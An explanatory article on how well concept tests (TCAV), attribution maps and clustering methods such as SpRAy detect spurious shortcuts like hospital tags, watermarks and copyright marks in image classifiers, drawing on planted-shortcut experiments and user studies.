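# Detecting shortcuts that no predefined concept set names

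## What concept tests can find and what they miss

Shortcut detection is the search for cues that a trained machine-learning model relies on even though they have nothing to do with its task. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who is given a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model will soon be used in a hospital, but it bases its decisions on a hospital tag on the film, and she does not know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know whether the standard tools for explaining a model would lead her to it.

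A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The label is the answer the model learns to give, here arthritis or no arthritis. Statistics can't determine whether a connection is meaningful. A tag may predict a patient's age very well in a collection of hand X-rays, but only someone who knows medicine can say that the tag has no clinical bearing on age.

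Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the objects were moved elsewhere. Test images from the same source as the training images cannot separate the three rules, however many images are used.

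### Test scores and attribution maps

The engineer would probably look first at the model's AUC, the usual accuracy figure for a medical classifier. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two arthritic knees score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy knees score 0.7 and 0.2, the arthritic knee scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model that ranks knees by hospital tag can have the same AUC as one that ranks them by the state of the joint, as long as the test films come from the same hospitals as the training films.

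Next she might turn to attribution maps, which are images showing how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the class output changes when a pixel changes slightly. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and another, Integrated Gradients, adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

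A map covers one image at a time, so the engineer would have to open a film that carries the tag, request the explanation for the class that the tag predicts, notice the bright patch and interpret it. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) makes the general criticism that such maps show which part of an image a model uses but not what it has detected there. A bright corner could mean the tag, the edge of the film or a shadow from the scanner.

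### How TCAV works

Researchers developed concept tests to identify what a model relies on. A concept is a property that a person can name and illustrate with examples, such as "stripes" or "hospital tag". An audit's concept set is the finite list of concepts it tests. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known test, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

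The analyst first collects two sets of images, one showing the concept and one chosen at random. The sets can be small; Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine for one of their tests. The analyst runs both sets through the model and records the activations, the numbers that the neurons of one chosen layer produce. These numbers place each image as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. She then fits a linear classifier, which places a flat boundary between the concept points and the random points. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the arrow perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the concept's side.

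If the classifier separates the two sets well, the layer encodes the concept. That alone does not mean the model uses it. To measure use, the analyst takes the images of one class, say arthritic knees, and calculates for each how the class output would change if its activations moved a tiny step along the CAV. This is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations of image x, h for the part of the network that turns activations into the class output, ∇h for the gradient of h, and v for the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

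TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) take a score near 1 to mean that the concept pushes predictions toward the class, a score near 0 to mean that it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 to mean that it has no consistent effect.

A layer with two neurons is enough for an example. Suppose films with a hospital tag have average activations of (5, 1) and random films (1, 4). One accepted way to get a CAV is to subtract the averages, which gives (4, −3), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length 1. Let the output for "arthritis" be the product of the two activations, so that the gradient at (a, b) is (b, a). Five arthritic knees then give these values:

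| Knee | Activations | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| B | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 0.8 |
| C | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| D | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0.6 |
| E | (5, 2) | (2, 5) | −1.4 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score for "hospital tag" is 0.8. Knee E has the largest sensitivity but counts no more than any other image, because the score ignores size. The example requires a nonlinear output function, such as a product. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that when only linear operations follow the chosen layer, every image has the same gradient, so a single CAV can score only 0 or 1.

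The score still needs a significance test, because any two sets of random images also yield a CAV, and that meaningless CAV also yields a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs with the same concept examples and different random sets, train further CAVs on pairs of random sets, and accept the concept only if the two groups' mean scores differ at p < 0.01. The random group usually averages close to 0.5. The knee model's score of 0.8 would be meaningful only if it differed significantly from the random group's scores.

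Even so, Wenkmann and Garreau note that the same model and concept may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to one over the number of random images, but the score need not stabilize with it. Schnoor and colleagues trace this to the all-or-nothing vote. When a concept has little influence, S(x) is close to zero and tiny fluctuations flip its sign. They replace the vote with a smooth value that stays near one half when S(x) is near zero.

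### What the tests find when the concept is on the list

Concept tests have a fairly good record on concepts that somebody has thought to test. Kim and colleagues confirmed that two widely used image classifiers depend on red for fire engines and on stripes for zebras, and they found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron". They also checked their method against an approximately known answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks on versions whose captions varied in reliability, and then removed the captions to see how much each network's accuracy fell. The networks had relied mostly on the picture for cabs, but some had relied on the caption for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely followed this pattern.

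Fifty people used attribution maps to answer the same question for two of the four networks. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Results are less clear on real images. Nicolson and colleagues tested a skin-cancer classifier for three suspected shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers in the photograph. The evidence for dark corners was weak. For rulers, the score was above chance in one layer and below it in another, although the CAVs of the two layers were almost equally accurate, and the researchers drew no conclusion. Because rulers were on their list, they at least knew that the question was unresolved.

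### Four ways to be missing from the list

TCAV requires the analyst to choose a concept when collecting examples, and every later step depends on that choice. The boundary separates examples of the concept from random images, the CAV points toward the concept, the derivative measures sensitivity in that direction, and the significance test compares the CAV with random directions. TCAV does not compute the gradient's component at right angles to the CAV, which for knee A is 3.4, nearly three times the component of 1.2 along the CAV.

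Kim and colleagues called their concepts "user-defined" and acknowledged that no such interpretation covers every human concept. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) wrote that the methods' "discovery power is severely limited" because people must first identify and label the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in models and found that the scores of other concepts did not reveal a shortcut that nobody had tested for.

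An unlisted shortcut can also distort the score of a listed concept. Nicolson and colleagues show that a CAV labelled "striped" may also point toward "red" if the two tend to occur together. If most of the engineer's examples of "bone spur" came from the hospital that tags its films, her bone-spur CAV would point partly toward the tag. She could then mistake a high score for evidence of sound medical reasoning when the model was relying on the tag.

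A shortcut can be missing from a concept set because nobody thought of it, because only a specialist could name it, because people can see it but have no word for it, or because people cannot see it.

Nobody thought to test for the knee tag, although "hospital tag" is an ordinary phrase and anyone could collect examples in an afternoon. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. The experimenters knew that paint smells but had not thought to control for it. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) call a concept unknown when the researcher cannot say beforehand that it answers the question, though she may recognise it once she sees it. A longer list of concepts helps, and language models can now propose one. But Peng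 and colleagues note that models built on such lists still require the expert or the language model to know the concept beforehand.

Other concepts are familiar only to specialists. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their concepts included microaneurysms and laser treatment scars, and they took the results to a medical expert. Adebayo and colleagues needed a board-certified radiologist to mark the regions of the hand that matter for bone age. These are legitimate diagnostic signs, but a shortcut can be just as technical. An engineer without medical training would see a laser scar as a pale spot or not notice it, and so would not list it as a concept to test. The straightforward remedy is to bring in a specialist, which costs money.

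A shortcut is harder to find when nobody has a word for the concept behind it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines form some concepts that people lack. Their example is the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts could see the whole board, but the move still surprised them, and the general idea behind it, if there was one, has no name. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. People can therefore learn such concepts, at least when they already know the field well.

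Hewitt and colleagues accept that enough ordinary words may describe anything visible, but they argue that a paragraph-length description is too clumsy to work with. The lack of a short name matters less in an audit, because TCAV runs on examples and would work with a pattern identified only by a number. However, someone must notice the pattern first, and people who list concepts tend to list things they have words for.

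Finally, some cues are invisible to people, so an auditor may not think to test for them. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that image models encode how a picture was taken and processed, including differences that may be imperceptible to people. These traces are easy to recover from a model's internal representations, and they can raise or lower its accuracy in recognizing the picture's content, depending on how they correlate with the labels. If one clinic photographs mostly sick patients and uses its own camera, a model can use the camera's traces to predict illness. Looking at the pictures will not reveal this, but an auditor who already suspects the camera can sort the images by the camera model in their file data and test that as a concept.

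### Detecting a shortcut and naming it

Detecting a shortcut means establishing that a model's output depends on something it should not depend on, and naming it means saying in words what that something is. TCAV starts from a named concept and tests whether the model's output depends on it, so it cannot detect a shortcut that the user has not named. Other methods separate the two steps. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), an overview of the field, lists the discovery of unknown confounding concepts among its open questions, and an answer would have to cover both detecting and naming them.

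Ghorbani and colleagues measured the gap between recognizing a concept and naming it, though for concepts in general and not only for shortcuts. Their program, ACE, needs no predefined list of concepts. It cuts the images of a class into segments, groups the segments that a neural network represents similarly, and scores each group with TCAV. For the class "basketball", the most important group showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. In a test with 30 people, participants correctly picked the one image out of six that did not belong 99% of the time. But when they were asked to describe a group in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

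People can also name a feature before they understand what it represents. Hewitt and colleagues cite the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. They suspect that what the unit captures differs from what people mean by sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has worked out, but the label makes it easy to assume that the two are the same. Similarly, a patch of film that an auditor labels "hospital tag" might turn out to be the tag together with the shadow beside it.

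Knowing that a model has a problem is useful, and so is knowing the cause. Suppose the engineer tests the knee model on films from a second hospital and its AUC drops from 0.9 to 0.7. She now knows that something is wrong, although a different mix of patients could also cause such a drop, and she can hold the model back. But she can't cover the tag, gather films without it, or check whether the next version of the model still depends on it until she knows that the tag is the shortcut.

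## The planted tag, stripe and blur experiments

Explanation tools are hard to judge on real models because nobody has a complete list of a real model's shortcuts. If a tool finds nothing, the model may be sound or the tool may have missed something. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with planted shortcuts, which are shortcuts that experimenters put in on purpose. The experimenters then know what the tool should find, even when the person using it does not.

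Two years earlier, the same group, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, had found in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that attribution maps could expose a model's reliance on the background of a photograph. The testers in that study knew which defect to look for. The group designed the 2022 experiments around the situation of the engineer with the knee model, who does not know.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that it took

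The experiments used three sets of images: X-rays of children's hands, which a network had to sort into five stages of growth from infancy to post-puberty; knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues altered the training images of a single class, for example by pasting a tag reading "MGH" onto every pre-puberty hand. In other versions, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. They count the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as non-visible, because a person is unlikely to notice it.

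A network trained on such images will probably pick up the signal, but this has to be checked. The check is a number called the spurious score:

SC = P( f(x with signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for image x, and j is the class that carried the signal in training. Suppose the model classifies none of 200 untagged hand films as pre-puberty. After the experimenter pastes the tag onto each film, the model classifies 180 of them as pre-puberty, so the spurious score is 180/200, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a planted signal, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

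These cut-offs exclude models that rely on the shortcut to an intermediate degree. If a tag changed a model's prediction on a third of the films, that would be a serious defect in a hospital, but the model would belong to neither group. The experiments therefore compare models that rely very heavily on the shortcut with models that hardly use it, which should make the shortcut easier for the tools to detect.

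### What the attribution maps showed

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. They compared the resulting maps using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

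The experiments included three main comparisons. For a tagged film, the known-signal measure compares the defective model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good because someone looking for the tag would see it on the model's map.

The cause-for-concern measure compares the defective model's map for an untagged film with a normal model's map for the same film. It covers the case where the engineer happens to open only untagged films. A high value is bad because it means the defective model's maps look like a normal model's.

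The false-alarm measure takes a tagged film and again compares the two models' maps. A high value is bad here too, since the normal model looks as guilty as the defective one. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the tag. For the hand X-rays, the averages were as follows:

| Measure and planted signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
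|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm against ideal map, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

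The maps highlight the tag when the film contains it and the model relies on it. They do much worse with the blur, where no method scores above 0.21, even though the experimenters know exactly where the ideal map should be bright.

The first and last rows show that a model can produce a similar map whether or not it relies on the tag. With the plain gradient, the map from a model that relies on the tag scores 0.65 for similarity to the ideal map, while the map from a model that ignores the tag scores 0.56. An engineer who saw a bright tag on the second map could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. Integrated Gradients separates the two models best, at 0.67 against 0.46, but the engineer would still have to judge that difference by eye, without a normal model for comparison.

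The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that the maps fail to reveal an unknown tag, but by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps are only weakly similar, so something about the defective model shows even on clean films. Only guided backpropagation produces maps that look nearly the same for both models. However, two normal networks that start from different random values also produce somewhat different maps, and the measure has no baseline to show how much of the dissimilarity comes from that. In any case, the engineer has only one model and one set of maps, so she cannot detect a difference without maps from another model.

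### TCAV with and without the right concept

For TCAV on the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects: three groups of finger joints, the two forearm bones, and the wrist. The planted signals could be added to that list or left off. Adebayo and colleagues fitted each concept's direction 100 times. They compared the scores of normal and defective models at a significance level of 0.05 with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

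When the planted signal was on the list, the test told the models apart for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. So putting the right concept on the list is necessary but may not be enough. Someone could suspect a blurred background, collect blurred examples, run the test properly and still fail to detect the shortcut.

When only the ordinary concepts remained, the test found no significant difference between normal and defective models for any of the three signals. This does not show that there is no difference, because a test with little data can miss quite large ones. With six scores on each side, one per part of the hand, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reaches the 0.05 level only if the largest gap between the two cumulative curves is at least five sixths, which means that nearly all of one model's scores must lie above nearly all of the other's. To show that the tag does not affect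 the remaining concepts, a researcher would have to say beforehand how large a difference matters and then show that the real one is smaller. The result does support the more modest conclusion that nobody should rely on the listed concepts to reveal an unlisted one.

Adebayo and colleagues also looked briefly at ACE, the segment-based program that needs no list of concepts. ACE can find a tag only if its first step, segmentation, isolates the tag from the rest of the image. Segmentation did this in 25% of the examples they tried, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

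Their remaining tool ranks training images by influence, meaning how much the model's error on a given test image would change if a training image were given more weight. If the engineer starts from a tagged film and finds tagged films at the top of the ranking, she has a clue. But she must choose a tagged film to start from, and then notice what the top images share. A common summary of such rankings can also mislead her. It counts how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image, and a high count is normally taken as a good sign, but in the defective models the count rose because the images in the class shared the tag.

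### Two hundred users

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the tools to 200 people, who had to decide whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Thirty were researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

Some participants were told about possible spurious signals and the rest were not. They saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence ranking, or in the control condition only the model's predictions. They answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). These are the median answers, with an asterisk where the researchers reported a statistically significant result:

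| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Control | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had TCAV scores and had been told what might be wrong rejected the defective model. Their median was 2, compared with 4 in the control group. SmoothGrad users who had received the same warning stayed at 3, even though their maps could highlight a visible signal.

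Among people who had not been told, the median rating for the defective model was 3 with each of the three explanations and 4 without one. All three lower medians are marked with an asterisk, so the explanations seem to have made people less willing to recommend the model, though not unwilling. For SmoothGrad and TCAV, the drop was specific to the defective model, since uninformed users given the same explanations rated the normal model 4. Influence ranking lowered both models' ratings to 3, which looks more like general doubt than detection of the defect.

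Adebayo and colleagues call the tools "ineffective" when the signal is unknown. That word is therefore fair if the aim is to stop a bad model, but a little strong if the aim is to make people hesitate. The value of that hesitation depends on the hospital, since a 3 might lead to another round of testing or might be treated as a pass. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. In the control group, people who had been warned gave the normal model a median rating of 3 and the defective one a 4, which is the wrong way round, so a one-point difference is weak evidence.

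### Information that people do not see

The failure could lie in the explanations or in the people reading them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated the two by replacing the human reader with a classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in one class of dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-made images. For each artifact, they trained 100 defective networks and 100 clean ones. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to predict, from one explanation, whether its network was defective. Then they tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

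The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it found nothing useful in the explanations and 1 means it was always right.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
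| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every figure is above 0.5. Concept extraction, here meaning reading a fixed set of concepts from the network's activations, mostly did worst. Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the classifier could tell whether the network was defective even from the attribution map of an image that did not contain the artifact and did not belong to the class it was planted in. Its accuracy on these images was at least 0.98. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in those maps that a person could have used, although they did not test this with users.

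They also found a problem with the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In a toy task, they made up "explanations" of pure noise. These scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect map, although the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between their own random images. The structural similarity index evidently depends heavily on the kind of images compared, so a rule of thumb for "moderate" similarity may not carry over from one collection to another.

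These results do not give the engineer a working detector. The classifier learned from 140 labeled networks, and the defective ones all shared the artifact it was later tested on, whereas she has one network and no labels. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each artifact, so their scores do not show whether a classifier trained on squares and stripes would recognize a model that relies on a hospital tag. The scores do show that the explanations contain information that people miss, so better ways of reading explanations might help, as well as better ways of producing them.

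### Better maps, and a missing baseline

A year later, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023). They trained models to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added one of three artifacts to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive films: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area across the lower part. The test films had the same artifact in the same proportion. The AUC rose with the proportion and was almost 1 at 100%, so anyone choosing by AUC would have picked the most defective model.

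Sun and colleagues measured how many of the artifact's pixels were among the 10% that the map ranked highest, using only films on which the artifact changed the prediction. They also checked whether the map changed when the prediction did. Gradient-based methods did badly. Guided backpropagation, for example, highlighted the artifacts about equally whether or not the model relied on them.

SHAP did best among the methods that work on a finished model. It estimates how much each image patch contributes by hiding patches in different combinations. It was very good with tags but poor with the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one patch. Attri-Net, a network that computes its prediction from its own attribution maps, had the best balance overall, but it can't be used to explain a finished model of another kind.

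This does not really contradict the 2022 results. Sun and colleagues used films that contained artifacts and scored the maps against the artifacts' known positions, which corresponds to the known-signal measure. They found that some maps point to the artifact much more reliably than others. They did not test whether a person who didn't know about the artifact would notice it, and they name experiments with people as the next step.

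The baseline missing from the cause-for-concern measure is at the centre of Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained 12 normal networks that differed only in their random starting values and compared them with 24 networks that had something wrong with them. For a given image, they computed an anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the suspect network's map to the 12 normal maps) / (average distance between the normal maps)

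If the normal maps lie 0.2 apart on average and the suspect's map lies 0.3 from them, the score is 1.5. A method detects a network if the network's average score over 50 images is higher than that of every normal network.

All five methods tested caught most of the networks with gross defects, which would show up as lower accuracy on ordinary test images anyway. Most of the methods did worse on subtler defects. In four of the networks, the experimenters had written the number of the correct class in the corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100% of the training images. Integrated Gradients detected all four, guided backpropagation detected two, and the other three methods detected one each.

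The methods ranked quite differently on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. Caricatures, which draws an image of what a layer responds to, found all six backdoors, while Integrated Gradients found one. No method detected any of the networks trained without a particular class or on photographs with blurred faces. Someone who does not know what is wrong with a model therefore cannot tell which of these methods to trust.

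Denain and Steinhardt also used AUC to measure whether the anomaly score is highest on the images where the network goes wrong. For the corner numbers, Integrated Gradients reached 0.82, 0.77 and 0.85 when up to half of the training images carried a number, but only 0.42 when all of them did. Across all the methods and defects they tried, more than half of the AUCs were between 0.4 and 0.6, close to guessing.

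The tests were meant to be easier than a real audit, where models differ in much more than their random starting values and the auditor seldom has a dozen healthy copies for comparison. A pass therefore proves little, but a failure is strong evidence that the method would miss the same defect in practice.

### Newer experiments, from 2025 and 2026

The studies above tested the explanation methods available at the time, mostly on small networks or on ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. Researchers still plant shortcuts, and in the most recent results the false alarms look worse than they did in 2022.

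In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark was useless as a cue. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, since their AUC was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

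The researchers then measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area, relative to the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without a watermark and around 2 with one, whichever data the network had trained on. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether it had been a useful or useless cue in training explained 2 to 3%. The methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without any watermarked images. The attribution maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use a network.

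Clark and colleagues also reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that high values stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks on the same pictures. Three of the five methods now generally gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. Their maps apparently reflected the raw pixel values more than anything the networks had learned.

Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of each pixel's contribution, so a map that separates evidence for "dog" from evidence against it might do better. The 2 to 3% is small but clearly not zero, which fits what Cardozo and colleagues had found. A program that averages over thousands of maps can detect a trace of the shortcut, but a person looking at a bright watermark in a single map has little chance of seeing it.

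Developers also use planted shortcuts to show that their new tools work. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that links a mistake on a test image to specific pixels in specific training images. In its main test, the researchers put a patch on some of the dogs in the training set, then pasted the same patch onto ships and traced the resulting errors back to the training images. The method could save an auditor a lot of work once a patched ship turns up. But the researchers made the patched ships themselves, so the test doesn't show how an auditor would find such images without already knowing about the patch.

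Other researchers have planted a wider range of defects, as in the benchmark of 130 image models that accompanies *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), or moved from planted defects to real ones. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) starts with a synthetic benchmark and then examines models that handle both images and text. When one such model had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, a top-ranked concept was "wiring", which nobody had planted. It covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

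Concept tests can also raise false alarms when the concept and the diagnosis go together in the audit images. Adebayo and colleagues had thought TCAV less prone to false alarms than attribution maps, but Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without any planted artifact, then audited it on photographs in which a microscope lens appeared on more and more of the melanomas. The classifier could not have learned to use the lens, but concept activation vectors gave the lens substantial importance throughout. The score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the concept from the activations, also rose as the lens and melanoma became more closely linked. A vector fitted to lenses that appear mostly on melanomas points partly toward whatever the network uses to recognize melanoma, just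 as the bone-spur vector points partly toward the hospital tag.

ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, measures how much a layer's activations vary from image to image and divides that variation among all the listed concepts and the diagnosis. Where two concepts overlap, the one more strongly linked to the activations gets the shared part. In the audits of the clean classifier, the lens received less than 1% in the last two layers. Across ten classifiers trained with the lens on 0 to 90% of the melanomas, its share at the output, relative to the other listed concepts and the diagnoses, rose from about 0 to 43%.

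The division also leaves a remainder, the share of the variation that nothing on the list accounts for. Ordinary concept tests don't measure this. Rane and colleagues audited a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, using a list of 30 concepts. Age itself accounted for about 77% of the variation in the output, and the other concepts together for less than 1%, leaving about 22%. Some of that could come from an unlisted shortcut, or from a listed concept that the network encodes in a way a linear method only partly captures. ICON cannot yet distinguish the two. A large remainder is a sign that the list may be incomplete, but an auditor cannot use it to identify the missing concept or find examples of it.

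## Source tags on horse photographs, found by clustering attribution maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that computes an attribution map for every image of a class and sorts the maps into groups. An auditor can use the groups to find images that the model classifies in an unusual way, even when nobody can yet say what is unusual about them. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers use the name for models that rely on shortcuts.

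In their main example, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that was a standard test for image classifiers for years. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a ranking score) of about 82 out of 100 for the network and 80 for the Fisher vector classifier.

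The network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, while many of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, and those photographs came from the same online collection of horse pictures. The people who built and used the benchmark had apparently not noticed the tags.

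To test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognized a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's prediction changed from car to horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. They edited only a few images, but the Fisher vector classifier also recognized considerably more of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones across the test photographs.

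Members of the group had already found the tag by inspecting maps by hand, and they reported it in 2016. For the tag, the 2019 clustering experiment was therefore a test with a known answer, like a test that uses a planted shortcut, except that this shortcut had entered the data by accident.

### How spectral relevance analysis works

The method is called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output for a class among the pixels of the image. LRP works backward from the output. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixels' shares therefore add up to the output:

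Σ R_p = f(x)

Here R_p is the relevance of pixel p and f(x) is the output for image x.

Next, the program shrinks every map to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the relevance within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, which gave 400 numbers per image. They got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

The program then builds a similarity graph by linking each map to its k nearest neighbours, the maps whose 400 numbers differ least from its own. For a class with n images, k is roughly the logarithm of n.

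To judge how many clusters the graph contains, the program writes the links as a matrix W, with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The difference between them is the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

Suppose someone gives every map i a number x_i and pays a cost for each link, equal to the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. The total cost is xᵀLx. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, all the maps in one piece can have the number 1 and all those in the other −1, and the cost is zero. Each separate piece adds one zero to the eigenvalues of L, which are the costs of the cheapest ways to assign the numbers (scaled to a fixed size, and each unrelated to the ones before). If a few links join the pieces, the eigenvalue is small but no longer zero. Six maps are enough to show the pattern:

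| Links among six maps | Eigenvalues of L | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups of three | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| The same groups, joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 2 |
| Every map linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 |

The estimated number of clusters is the number of small eigenvalues before the first big jump, called the eigengap. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalized L so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images.

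Finally, a person looks at the images and maps in each cluster, especially clusters far from the rest, and decides what they have in common.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The four clusters showed a horse and rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. When the researchers ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, horses came first and boats second. The boat maps highlighted the water, and the boats counted as evidence against "boat".

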